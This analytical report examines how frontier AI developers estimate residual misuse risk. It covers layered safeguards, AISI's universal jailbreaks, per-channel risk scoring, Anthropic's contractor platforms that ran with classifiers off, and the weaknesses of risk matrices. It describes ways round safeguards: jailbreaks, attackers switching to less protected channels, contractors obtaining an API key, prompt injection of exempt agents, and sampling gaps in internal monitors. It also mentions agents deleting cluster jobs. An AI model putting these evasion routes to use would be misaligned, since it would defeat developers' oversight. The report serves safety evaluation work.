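AISI prefers to measure how much effort defeating a safeguard takes. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, AISI's May 2025 summary of joint work with Redwood Research, MATS and MIT, describes a hypothetical developer that has testers attack its safeguards and estimates the effort a malicious user would need. Effort is a better measure against an opponent who learns, because it includes the effort spent learning.

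### Layers that fail together

Developers usually stack several controls so that one catches what another misses. How much this helps depends on whether they miss the same things.

If refusals, a classifier and monitoring each miss 10 percent of misuse attempts, the share that gets past all three depends on whether their failures are correlated. It is 0.1 percent (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) if the failures are independent, but 10 percent if all three miss the same attempts, because the second and third controls then add nothing.

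In one intermediate case, 2 percent of attempts have some feature that none of the three controls can detect. The controls fail independently on the remaining attempts, and each control still misses 10 percent of all attempts. Together they miss about 2 percent, twenty times the figure for independent controls. The table applies these rates to ten attempts a year.

| Overlap between failures | Attempts that all three miss | Successful attempts |
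|---|---|---|
| None beyond chance | 0.1 percent | One every 100 years |
| A shared blind spot of 2 percent | About 2 percent | One every 5 years |
| Complete | 10 percent | One a year |

A developer that tested each control separately would get 10 percent every time, whichever row was true. Separate tests don't measure how often the controls fail together, so multiplying their results means guessing that the failures are independent. Without evidence on whether they are, Srivastava recommends reporting the whole range of possible values. For two controls that miss 10 and 20 percent, the range for both failing together is zero to 10 percent.

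Different controls will probably miss some of the same attempts at misuse. The same company may have trained and tested them all on the same list of threats. The Frontier Model Forum warns that internal safety teams can have blind spots for organisational reasons, and a team's blind spot is likely to affect every control it builds. Attackers also search for attempts that get past all the controls.

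The Frontier Model Forum describes testing controls individually, to find weak components, and together, to see how the system behaves in realistic use. Combined testing measures the joint failure rate directly, but by the 3/n rule, showing that the full stack misses less than 0.1 percent of attempts takes about 3,000 trials without a miss, and the result covers only the kinds of attempt the testers made. Because testing everything together is often impractical, the developer in AISI's example evaluates components separately and combines the results into one estimate of how much they slow an attacker down. The accuracy of that estimate depends on its assumptions about how the components overlap.

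### Published results

AISI reported in its December 2025 Frontier AI Trends Report that it had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested. With these jailbreaks, it got answers to forbidden requests that were about as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards, so the layers of safeguards failed together against a skilled attacker.

However, the effort required had risen sharply. AISI tested two leading systems, released six months apart, on biological misuse. The earlier one took an expert 10 minutes and the later one more than seven hours, roughly forty times as long. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer. It also cautions that an answer from a model does not necessarily create risk, since it may be wrong or too difficult for a beginner to use.

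Progress was uneven, with some recent systems broken by basic, widely available attacks and others only after many hours of specialist work. Safeguards outside biology were often much weaker. Even within one category of misuse, some systems answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak. Models with openly downloadable weights were especially hard to protect, because users can remove the safeguards and the developer can no longer repair them. More capable models were not noticeably better defended. In data from a public attack competition, capability accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation in robustness. AISI attributes the differences mostly to how much work each company had put into its defences.

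Cyber safeguards gave a similar result in spring 2026. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI developed a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied for the test, including in longer sessions where the model acts as an agent, as Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* also reports. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI could not confirm the operating effectiveness of the final version because the version it was given to test had a configuration problem.

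Anthropic's classifiers did better in at least one exercise, in which the Frontier Model Forum reports that they withstood thousands of hours of human red-teaming aimed at finding a universal jailbreak. This need not conflict with AISI's findings, since the versions, testers and rules may all have differed. But thousands of hours of testing by many people of mixed ability are not equivalent to thousands of independent trials, and one exceptional tester can matter more than all the others combined.

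Some of these figures may already be out of date. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If attackers could also automate the search for jailbreaks, the hours a human expert needs to find one would overstate how well a safeguard protects.

Bug bounties, in which a company pays outsiders to report weaknesses, help developers track such changes after release. Anthropic uses them to assess the classifiers that guard against chemical and biological misuse. It also fixes the jailbreaks it finds, searches for universal ones already widely available, and manually vets users it exempts from the classifiers. If a bounty programme produces few reports, the control may be strong, or the reward may be too small to attract the best people. The Frontier Model Forum says results depend heavily on financial incentives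 and on how closely the test resembles real use. Many developers therefore give testers at least as much access as they expect attackers to have, which should make the estimates conservative.

The figures for Astra are OpenAI's own, and its announcement gives the percentages without the number of requests behind them, so readers cannot work out an upper bound. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* adds that the improvement also holds over longer sessions and that both internal and external testers contributed to the evidence. The improvement from 59 to 91.5 percent is large enough to be believable as a comparison. But 91.5 percent is a much weaker estimate of how often Astra would refuse a determined criminal, who would not be limited to the requests OpenAI chose for the test.

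### From hours of effort to a share of risk

Calculating residual risk requires the share of attempts that the controls stop. To derive that share from a figure of seven hours of expert effort, a developer has to estimate how much effort would-be attackers are willing to make.

Suppose ten groups want to misuse a model. Six would give up within an hour, three within an afternoon, and one would persist for months. A safeguard that takes ten minutes to defeat stops none of them, while a safeguard that takes seven hours stops nine. If nine of the ten were persistent, the seven-hour safeguard would stop only one. It would also stop fewer groups if someone published a working jailbreak, because other groups could copy it in minutes. AISI's ten-minute result relied on a weakness that was already public.

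AISI's example uses an "uplift model" for this step. The model estimates how far the safeguards would deter real misuse. Its inputs are the effort that testers measured, tests of the AI model's dangerous abilities, and assumptions about who the attackers are. The example then uses the result in a safety case. The Frontier Model Forum says some developers have begun to explore similar models, using surveys of experts to estimate how many attackers there might be and how skilled and patient they are. It suggests varying each input to see which ones change the answer most. In the example of ten groups, that input would be the attackers' patience, which the developer knows least about.

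Ziosi and colleagues conclude that the evidence on how well controls for frontier AI work is "severely limited". Under risk management standards, organisations should take operating effectiveness into account, including the possibility that a control fails. This is fairly manageable in older fields, where practitioners have learned the limits of their controls over years of use. Many controls on frontier models are recent, and some have no sustained record outside tests. Ziosi and colleagues list how to describe the operating effectiveness of these controls as an open problem, and see no consensus on it.

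A developer that estimates that its controls are 90 percent effective would do well to repeat its risk calculation at 60 and 99 percent, since published tests have so far rarely given strong grounds for ruling out either figure.

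## Scoring across products, access channels and user groups

An effectiveness figure of 90 or 99 percent applies only where the controls run, and the same model may have them in a consumer app but not on another platform. The users also differ, since anyone can open an account on an app, but only employees can use a model deployed inside the company that built it.

A developer therefore needs a separate residual risk score for each access channel (each way people reach the model), and often for separate groups of users within a channel. Banks that follow the Wolfsberg Group's guidance likewise rate delivery channels and clients separately.

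### The grid

Seven channels cover most of the ways people use frontier models. One is the API (application programming interface), which lets other companies' software send requests to a model. The table describes typical arrangements, though details vary between developers.

| Channel | Users | Main controls | What the developer can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer app | Anyone with an account | Refusals, classifiers, monitoring, account bans | Whole conversations, linked to an account |
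| API | Businesses and programmers, plus the users of their software | The same, plus any checks the business makes on its own users | Requests, but often not the person behind them |
| Cloud resale | Customers of a cloud company that sells access | Refusals; the rest depends on the agreement between the two companies | Whatever the cloud company shares |
| Vetted users with exemptions | Approved researchers and security teams | Vetting and monitoring, with some classifiers off | Who the organisation is, and its requests if the developer keeps them |
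| Contractor platforms | People paid to rate the model's answers or attack it | Hiring checks, and classifiers if they are on | Transcripts, but alerts only if logging is on |
| Internal use | Employees and the AI agents they run | Employment checks, restricted permissions, monitoring | Most activity, though staff and software check only part of it |
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the model | Refusals, until a user removes them | Almost nothing after the download |

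The last column affects the scores because developers estimate the number of attempts partly from the misuse they detect. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., October 2026) described a monitoring method that Anthropic had used since June. After each answer, the system instructs Claude to assess the conversation, and the assessment includes the type of harm and a priority for human review. The method revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed, so earlier counts of attempts were probably too low.

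On Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1 percent. These figures measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so they don't count misuse that both missed.

API traffic is harder to judge when the developer keeps no record of it, as some business customers prefer, because a weapons project or a long hacking campaign can consist of requests that each look harmless. Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the security blog rud.is. Anthropic had already seen attackers use stolen accounts and API keys against the customers who owned them, and it caught several of these attacks only by comparing many requests over time.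 It had announced a major data retention project in May but decided not to set a new public goal for it.

Monitoring of internal use also has gaps. According to rud.is, one of Anthropic's monitors checks 25 percent of potentially impactful actions by common coding agents, but only 0.2 percent of most other internal traffic in which the model uses tools. If the monitor picks requests at random, someone who sends 100 harmful requests through the less closely watched traffic has an 82 percent chance of avoiding every check. A second monitor might still catch some of the requests. Anthropic built this system mainly to find models that misbehave on their own, but a malicious employee could exploit the same gaps. In one incident, an employee whose AI use nobody logged started agents on a sensitive computing cluster. Anthropic noticed only after one of the agents had deleted a large number of jobs.

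### Different safeguards for the same model

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have identical weights. Fable 5 is on general release and has broader blocking classifiers, while Mythos 5 is available only by invitation through Project Glasswing, an effort to secure critical software. Anthropic also gave Fable 5's classifiers a larger safety margin than those of earlier models, so they block any request that does not look very clearly safe. As a result, they turn away more people with legitimate questions.

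Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share weights, so a capability test of those weights gives the same result for both, but their residual risks can differ a lot. Fable 5 has many users, all subject to strong classifiers. Mythos 5 has weaker classifiers, and its score depends more on whether Anthropic has invited the right organisations and whether those organisations protect their accounts.

OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-6 Astra. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities. OpenAI has to score the more restricted product that everyone else gets.

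Developers also give exemptions to organisations that test models before release. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company responded to incidents in such outside environments by asking every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of best practices. These testers are probably among the people least likely to attempt catastrophic misuse, but almost any attempt they made would meet fewer obstacles.

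An outsider might also hijack an exempt user's agent through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material the agent reads. rud.is reports that Anthropic considers it extremely unlikely that anyone would get meaningful help with a biological weapon this way. One reason it gives is that people could use the same trick to get free computing for ordinary work, which would be easier and more profitable, yet nobody is known to have done so on a significant scale. This is decent evidence that the attack is hard, but weaker evidence about someone who needs only a few answers and does not care about profit.

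The most capable model may have no outside users. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reports that Anthropic's employees heavily use a model that appears to be more powerful than Mythos 5 and that the company does not plan to release. A scoring grid that lists only commercial products would omit this model, even though a dishonest employee could misuse it.

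So far, the serious misuse that Anthropic has found mostly involves its less restricted models. Its September threat intelligence report (Anthropic, 2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in which people used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Mint's *AI for bioweapons?* adds that only one case involved a Fable or Mythos model. This may mean that the tighter controls on these models work. But these newer models were available for only part of the period, and the report includes only misuse that Anthropic detected.

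The one exception was a case of distillation, in which people collect a model's answers in bulk to train another model. A successful campaign can reproduce some of the original's abilities without its safeguards, and the developer cannot see how people use the copy. For scoring, the copy belongs in the same row as open weights.

Sorting users into groups is also harder than it looks from the grid. The Hungarian news site 444 reports in *Maga az Anthropic adott ki közleményt* (2026) that researchers in the biological cases got around controls meant to keep out users from unsupported regions, and tried to hide the purpose of their work. Mint describes one case in which Anthropic's systems blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could have made the chikungunya virus more dangerous. Judging by the application, the researchers were civilians, but they intended to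 do the work at a military institute.

### The contractor platforms at Anthropic

Anthropic disclosed the largest known gap of this kind in its Risk Report of August 2026. The company pays contractors to rate and attack models on what it calls human feedback platforms. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes in detail what went wrong.

In May 2025, Anthropic first deployed models with classifiers that block help with biological weapons, but those classifiers did not run on any traffic from the human feedback platforms until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms, and they produced around 133 million exchanges with the models. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations rather than just rate a fixed set of answers.

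The cause was a software flag that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have flagged, so reviewers received no alerts. The transcripts still existed, but nobody had a reason to search them.

The hiring checks were an inadequate substitute. Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and Anthropic found that many vendors "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors". CB-1 concerns people of limited means who want an existing weapon. Anthropic thinks such a person could probably have got a job with one of the vendors before April 2026, for example as a red-teamer.

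After discovering the gap, Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 5 check everything the contractors had written during the period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations with both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

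This is fairly reassuring about the 62 transcripts. The red-teaming transcripts are a bigger problem, because a red-teamer who asks for help with a pathogen appears to be doing their job. If a random sample of 30 of the 378 transcripts is clean, the 95 percent upper bound on the number of bad ones in the full set is still about 35. There is no particular reason to think the true number was near that high, but the review checked the most plausible route for misuse less closely than the others. Its result also depends on how much misuse Sonnet 5 missed among the 133 million exchanges.

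Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short. It argues that meaningful help with a biological weapon takes repeated interaction over weeks. But the contractors averaged about 2,700 exchanges each, so someone could have spread a project over many short conversations. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) also doubts that long interaction is always necessary, since an attacker may be stuck on only one or a few steps, like the group planning the station attack.

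In its February report, Anthropic did not treat the human feedback platforms as a source of risk. The company has now corrected that report's rating for existing chemical and biological weapons from very low to low. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* gives the new wording as "low but not negligible".

Raising the rating was reasonable even though the review found no clear misuse, because an unprotected channel adds to residual risk even if no one has exploited it yet. Anthropic also concluded that the discovery implied an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". thezvi agrees that these unknown issues are the right main worry. He adds that if someone claimed to have bypassed the classifiers, he would think there was a good chance they had used a channel where the classifiers weren't running rather than a jailbreak.

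### Adding up the channels

An invented example shows how much a small unprotected channel can matter. Suppose people make the following numbers of serious misuse attempts each year. The miss rate is the share of attempts that the controls fail to stop. An assisted attempt is one in which the model gives the person the help they wanted, though they may still fail later.

| Channel | Attempts a year | Miss rate | Assisted attempts a year |
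|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer app | 10 | 1 percent | 0.10 |
| API | 5 | 2 percent | 0.10 |
| Exempt users | 0.05 | 100 percent | 0.05 |
| Contractors | 0.2 | 100 percent | 0.20 |
| All channels | 15.25 | 3 percent | 0.45 |

The residual is 0.45 assisted attempts a year, or about one every two years. The controls stop 14.8 of the 15.25 attempts, so their average effectiveness is 97 percent. This average does not show the main problem, which is that contractors account for 44 percent of the residual but make only 1.3 percent of the attempts.

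The average is also a poor guide to what the developer should fix. Halving the miss rate in the app, which has by far the most attempts, would prevent 0.05 assisted attempts a year. Giving contractors the same controls as API customers would prevent 0.196, almost four times as many.

Other ways of averaging are worse. If every channel counts equally, the average miss rate is 51 percent, which makes the controls look far weaker than they are. A developer could instead average the residuals, which gives 0.11 per channel, but adding a fifth channel with no misuse would lower this to 0.09 without making anything safer.

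Summing avoids these problems. Launching a harmless product does not lower the total, and splitting a channel in two does not change it. But a sum counts any channel missing from the list as zero risk. Without the contractor row, the total would be 0.25, with no sign that a channel was missing. Anthropic's February assessment had this flaw.

Adding up attempts also assumes that they would all do about the same harm. Exempt users may be professional biologists, who could do much more with the model's help than most app users. If an assisted attempt by an exempt user did ten times as much harm as one by anyone else, exempt users' share of the total would rise from 11 percent to 56 percent. A developer that wants to sum harm instead of attempts therefore needs a severity estimate for each row.

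The developer could also report only its worst cell, which here is contractors at 0.2. This reveals a gap that the average hides, and it requires no arithmetic across channels, so it also works with verbal ratings such as low and high. However, it leaves out the other 0.25, and it depends on how finely the developer divides the grid. If ten vendors supplied the contractors and each had its own row, every vendor would score 0.02 and the worst cell would become the app or the API at 0.1, even though the same contractors would still be using the same unprotected platform.

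The sum is the best of these measures for total risk. The largest cells are more useful for deciding what to fix, as long as the developer doesn't split a shared weakness across many rows. Anthropic describes its Risk Reports as quantifying risk across all its deployed models, which requires some way of combining channels, but it publishes its ratings in words rather than numbers. A reader who sees only "low" cannot tell whether most of the risk comes from one unprotected platform or many small leaks.

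### When attackers change channels

The example assumes that each attacker stays in one channel, but in practice someone the app refuses can try another. If one of the ten app users each year gets a contractor job instead, the contractor row rises from 0.2 to 1.2. The total residual more than triples, from 0.45 to 1.44, even though the developer's controls have not changed.

Each attacker who switches from the app to the contractor platform adds 0.99 assisted attempts, because the chance of being stopped falls from 99 percent to zero. Less than one switch every two years would double the residual. Improving a strong channel can therefore backfire. Halving the app's miss rate prevents 0.05 assisted attempts a year, but that reduction disappears if the stricter controls drive one app attempt in 200 to the contractor platform.

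There may be fewer switches than this, because applying for a contractor job takes time and leaves a record, and an attacker has to know or guess that the platform is less protected. Even Anthropic did not know that for eleven months. But a contractor could have discovered the gap by asking a forbidden question and getting an answer.

Contractors did move between channels in another incident, which The Next Web also describes. A few people at data-labelling vendors exploited a platform flaw to get an API key, then used the key to reach models outside their assigned work. The key worked for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the classifiers that block biological content. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes. The contractors did not get the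 weights or any customer data. thezvi considers biological misuse unlikely in this case and worries more about distillation.

The incident also shows why a developer cannot score a restricted model's risk by considering only its official users. Even if the organisations invited to use Mythos Preview were entirely trustworthy, contractors would still have had access to it.

Attackers with more money and skill may try to steal a model's weights. Anthropic listed weight theft and abuse of trusted users' exemptions among the ways an attacker might get sustained help. Its current security standard covers cybercriminal groups and corporate spies, but not states or sophisticated insiders. Drawing on the company's own analysis, rud.is notes that theft becomes more attractive as Anthropic tightens customer checks and makes distillation harder. A developer could therefore lower the risk scores of its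 ordinary channels while increasing the number of people trying to steal the model.

Past attempts are a poor guide to a channel's future risk if attackers can easily switch channels. A more cautious score would use the highest miss rate among the channels a particular attacker has the means to enter. The channel with that rate might be the app or the API for a casual user, but it would have been the contractor platform for a patient group willing to spend months getting someone hired.

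### Exposure compared with a public API

Some studies summarise a whole release arrangement in one number. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use an exposure multiplier, which compares the harm a model would add under one form of access with the harm it would add through a public API:

added harm under an arrangement = exposure multiplier × added harm with a public API

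Each access channel has a multiplier relative to the public API, which scores 1. Restricted access should score below 1, because fewer dangerous people can use the model. Open weights can score above 1, because users can copy the model, retrain it, remove its safeguards and build it into autonomous tools.

Anterola and colleagues compare ways of releasing a model, but the same calculation works for the four channels in the example if all assisted attempts do equal harm. Relative to the API, which produces 0.1 assisted attempts, exempt users have a multiplier of 0.5 and contractors have a multiplier of 2. Contractors make a twenty-fifth as many attempts as API users, but their miss rate is 50 times as high. Restricting who can enter a channel doesn't guarantee a multiplier below 1 if the controls inside it are off.

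For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues calculate how low exposure would have to be to keep added harm below one billion dollars a year. Their answer is about 1.5 percent of public API exposure. For a limit of 500 million dollars, it is about 0.74 percent. The first figure implies that a public API would add roughly 67 billion dollars of harm a year:

1 billion ÷ 0.015 ≈ 67 billion

A restricted-access programme would have to cut that harm to one sixty-seventh of its size. The one-billion-dollar limit comes from laws such as California's, which apply it to a single incident, but the calculation adds up a year of attacks. The limit is therefore only a rough reference point here, and comparing the total with it would not show whether a company had broken the law.

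The target is only as reliable as its inputs, most of which are Anterola and colleagues' own assumptions. They took the figure of 500 billion dollars a year for global cyber damage from another study, but chose the multipliers, the division of harm between types of attack, the number of extra attacks and the chances of success themselves. They present the results as illustrative. They consider the evidence on how much each form of access reduces risk to be the weakest part of the model.

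Even the outside estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 100 billion to one trillion dollars. If added harm is proportional to this estimate, the 1.5 percent target becomes about 7.5 percent at the low end and 0.75 percent at the high end. Under the other assumptions, a public API exceeds the one-billion-dollar limit across the whole range. Whether access for trusted users would stay below that limit depends much more on the numbers chosen.

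A single multiplier can also hide differences between attackers. Identity checks might stop most petty criminals but few state agencies, which can set up convincing fake companies. If the agencies would cause most of the harm, halving the number of users might barely reduce the harm. Anterola and colleagues' more general equation helps by allowing a separate multiplier for each type of attack, but it requires evidence for each one.

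To check a claimed multiplier, Anterola and colleagues would want auditors to measure how often false applicants pass identity checks, how often users evade monitoring or break the safeguards, and how easily people can steal accounts or obtain access through someone else. They would also want evidence on how secure the weights are. The gap at Anthropic suggests that auditors should first send a few test requests through every channel to check whether the classifiers are on.

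## How residual risk is rated, and what a risk matrix loses

After testing its controls and reviewing its access channels, a developer has to say how much risk remains, in a form that executives and regulators can act on. One company uses a number out of 64, Google DeepMind uses a list of considerations, and Anthropic uses a short phrase such as "very low but not negligible". Readers cannot calculate the expected number of deaths per year from any of these.

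*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares the published frameworks of twelve AI companies with practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion was whether a company sets a risk tolerance, which is the most risk it will accept, stated as a probability and a severity. All twelve companies scored below 25 percent on this criterion, and they often defined thresholds with words like "severe" or "acceptable" without attaching a measurable condition. Stelling and colleagues concede that their scoring involves subjective judgment, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but anyone can check whether a framework contains a number.

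### A score out of 64

One of the twelve frameworks, apparently NVIDIA's, rates risks from 1 to 64. In its example, disinformation scores 49 before controls and 5 after.

If the scale is ordinal, meaning that it ranks risks without measuring how far apart they are, the drop from 49 to 5 shows only that the risk went down. It would mean that the controls removed about 90 percent of the risk only if equal ratios between scores meant equal ratios of harm, so that a risk scoring 40 was twice as bad as one scoring 20.

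A maximum of 64 suggests that the score is a product of smaller ratings. Suppose it multiplies a likelihood rating from 1 to 8 by a severity rating from 1 to 8. Then the score of 49 before controls must be 7 × 7, and the score of 5 after them must be 5 × 1 or 1 × 5, so the controls lowered the two ratings by a total of eight steps. The same published scores could therefore mean that expected harm fell by a factor of about 26, if each step represents a factor of 1.5, or by a factor of 100 million, if each step represents a factor of ten.

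### Google DeepMind's five factors

When a model has reached one of Google DeepMind's misuse thresholds, the company says the residual risk assessment "could take into account factors such as" the five in the table below. It doesn't calculate a score. The right-hand column shows how each factor relates to expected harm.

| Factor | What it affects |
|---|---|
| How well the mitigations work, for example refusal rates and resistance to jailbreaks | Chance that an attempt succeeds |
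| Likelihood and consequences of misuse, of later gains in capability, and of someone getting around the mitigations or turning them off | Number of attempts, chance of success and severity |
| Scope of the deployment | Number of people who could make an attempt |
| Capabilities and mitigations of other publicly available models | How much the release adds to risk that already exists |
| How often related events have happened, and how severe they were | Number of attempts and severity |

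This list is sensible and covers every term in the expected harm calculation. But the framework gives the factors no weights and has no rule for combining them, so two assessors could both follow it, study the same evidence, and disagree about whether the risk was acceptable. The first two factors also overlap. A working jailbreak is evidence both that the mitigations are weak and that someone will get around them, so an assessor who scored each factor separately would count it twice.

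The fourth factor is marginal risk, the risk a developer adds beyond what other available models and tools already make possible. Google DeepMind reasons that releasing its own model is less likely to increase risk materially if another company's model has reached the same threshold and has weaker protections. This is reasonable for a single release, because an attacker would probably choose the less protected model. But every developer can make the same argument. If five companies each compare themselves with the least careful of the others, each may conclude that it adds little risk, and none has a reason to improve. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could let standards weaken collectively over time.

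Google DeepMind considers its mitigations adequate if they have reduced the "increase in likelihood of harm" from a release to an acceptable level. Severity appears among the factors but not in this test for the final decision. Suppose two releases would each add one attack every thousand years, but one kind of attack would kill 300 people and the other three million. Read literally, the test treats them the same, though in practice the company may well accept only a smaller increase in likelihood when the harm is worse.

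The residual risk test for misuse applies only to external releases. Google DeepMind thinks its baseline controls, such as background checks and access restrictions, are enough to deal with misuse by insiders.

### Anthropic's ratings in February and August

In February 2026 Anthropic rated the risk from existing chemical and biological weapons as very low, and the risk from new ones as low with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic explains both ratings, and its reasoning about existing weapons is quite detailed.

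Anthropic worried most about universal jailbreaks that anyone could find with an internet search, because it expects a weapons project to need sustained help. An earlier analysis had predicted that highly effective ones would be available on at most one day in every five to ten, which would still give a six-month project between 18 and 36 days of access. Anthropic had learned of no such jailbreak in more than six months, which counts in favour of a low rating, but the jailbreaks it found privately took longer to fix than it had hoped.

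Anthropic then considered six other routes, not counting one that it redacted: finding a private jailbreak, getting one from somebody else, exploiting a trusted user's exemption, stealing the model's weights, using a copy that a thief has made available, and asking questions that look harmless. It thought all six were less likely than the main threat, and called several unlikely.

Nobody can calculate a total probability from six verbal judgments. If each route had a 5 percent chance of working for a determined group, and the chances were independent, there would be a 26 percent chance that at least one worked. If each had a 0.1 percent chance, the total would be 0.6 percent. "Unlikely" could reasonably describe either chance, so readers can't tell from the argument which total Anthropic had in mind.

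The contractor platforms were missing from this list, so Anthropic later raised the February rating to low. Its August rating for existing weapons was also low.

Anthropic's rating for new weapons stayed at low, again with substantial uncertainty, even though its view of the models had changed. In February it judged that its best model could not yet help well-resourced groups make new weapons. By August, according to The Next Web, it said its models may give the relevant groups significant uplift. The models still did not meet Anthropic's threshold, which it had changed in the meantime from AI that could "significantly help" such groups to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise.

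Anthropic's controls had also changed. In February, the only measure it listed against new weapons was continued monitoring of its models' capabilities. By August, it had what thezvi calls "draconian classifiers on everything biological". The added protection may have offset the added capability, in which case Anthropic was right to leave the rating unchanged. But the risk may also have risen substantially while staying within the range Anthropic calls low, and the rating would be the same in either case.

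A change in rating can be just as ambiguous. In August Anthropic also raised its rating for misaligned behaviour by its models from very low to low. According to a news report carried by the broker Webull, the company thought its existing arguments would probably still support "very low", but chose the more conservative rating because it had become less certain. So "low" partly expresses doubt about the estimate for misalignment, whereas for new weapons Anthropic reports its uncertainty separately, next to the rating. Commenting on the misalignment rating, thezvi complains that very low, low and medium have no strict definitions, which makes the conclusion "kind of vibey".

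Anthropic applies its February rating for existing weapons both to the risk it adds beyond other developers and to the risk the whole industry would pose if every developer had similar models and practices. But if several rivals offered attackers the same help, Anthropic might add almost no risk while the industry's total was large.

METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded that the February report did not adequately support its "very low" rating for the risk from automated research, which is separate from misuse.

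### What one cell can hold

A risk matrix is a grid with bands of likelihood along one side and bands of severity along the other. Each cell has a rating, such as low or high, and often a colour. Anthropic publishes no grid for its weapons ratings, but it also sorts risks into a few ordered classes, so its ratings have many of the same problems.

Suppose one cell covers a likelihood between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 a year, and a severity of 1,000 deaths or more. Two risks that belong in it are:

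| | Chance per year | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| First risk | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| Second risk | 1 in 100 | 10 million | 100,000 |

The second risk is a million times as large as the first, but both get the same rating. Ten million deaths is within the range estimated for COVID-19. Anthropic's February report cites an estimate that the pandemic caused between 7 and 13 million excess deaths.

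The likelihood band accounts for a factor of 100 in this gap, and the severity band, which has no upper limit, accounts for a factor of 10,000. Narrower likelihood bands would therefore help only a little. Matrix designers often leave the top severity band open, which causes little error when the worst case is a factory fire. But for a pathogen that can spread from person to person, most of the expected harm may come from outcomes far above the band's lower limit.

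Louis Anthony Cox, a risk analyst, called this fault range compression in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). He found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10 percent) of randomly chosen pairs of risks. In *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices* (2013), a study of matrices in the oil and gas industry, Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel add that people tend to avoid the categories at either end of a scale, which crowds even more risks into the middle cells.

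Wide bands are especially unhelpful for residual risk, because a developer wants to know how much its controls have reduced the risk. Controls that cut the chance of an attack from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 remove 90 percent of the risk but leave it in the same cell. A cut from 1 in 90 to 1 in 110 removes only 18 percent, but it moves the risk down a band and may improve its rating. A developer that wanted better ratings with little effort would therefore work on risks just above a boundary.

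### How a matrix reverses a ranking

A matrix can also put risks in the wrong order. Within the same likelihood band, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, one risk might have a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 1,000 people, so its expected harm is 0.1 deaths a year. Another might have a 1 in 100 chance of killing 900, so its expected harm is nine deaths a year. If a lower severity band covers attacks that kill between 50 and 999 people, the first risk falls in the higher band. Any matrix that rates the two cells differently will then rate the first risk as worse, although its expected harm is ninety times smaller.

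Cox showed that a risk matrix can systematically rate smaller risks above larger ones when the more severe risks are also less frequent. In his example, likelihood and severity both run from 0 to 1, and each axis is divided at 0.5. A risk below 0.5 on both axes is rated low, and a risk above 0.5 on one axis is rated medium. The likelihood and severity of every risk add up to 0.75. A risk with likelihood 0.4 and severity 0.35 is rated low, and the product of the two is 0.14. A risk with likelihood 0.15 and severity 0.6 is rated medium, though its product is only 0.09.

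Apart from ties at the boundary, every risk rated medium in the example is smaller than every risk rated low, so a manager who fixed the medium risks first would do worse than one who chose at random. Cox calls matrices "worse than useless" in cases like this.

More severe misuse risks are probably rarer, though the relationship won't be exact. Fraud with a chatbot's help is common and does limited damage each time, while an engineered pandemic would be extremely rare and could kill millions. A risk matrix could perform fairly badly on a list of such risks, and how badly would depend on where its designer set the boundaries between categories.

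### Arithmetic with ranks

Many organisations turn the bands into numbers and calculate with them, for example by rating likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiplying the two. Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel point out that the resulting ranking of risks can depend on which end of the scale is called 1.

Suppose a matrix multiplies likelihood by severity, each rated from 1 to 5, with 5 the worst. A risk with likelihood 2 and severity 4 scores 8, so it ranks as less serious than a risk rated 3 on both, which scores 9. If the numbering is reversed so that 1 is the worst, the first risk is rated 4 and 2 and the second is still rated 3 and 3. Their scores are still 8 and 9, but lower scores are now worse, so the first risk ranks as more serious even though the judgments about both risks are the same.

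Subtracting a control score from an inherent risk score has a similar problem. Suppose a developer rates inherent risk and the strength of its controls, each from 1 to 5, and calls the difference residual risk. It then relabels the highest inherent risk category from 5 to 10, because the worst risks are much worse than the rest. The categories keep their order, so on an ordinal scale the new labels are as good as the old ones.

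| | Inherent score | Control score | Residual, old labels | Residual, new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogen attack | 5, relabelled 10 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
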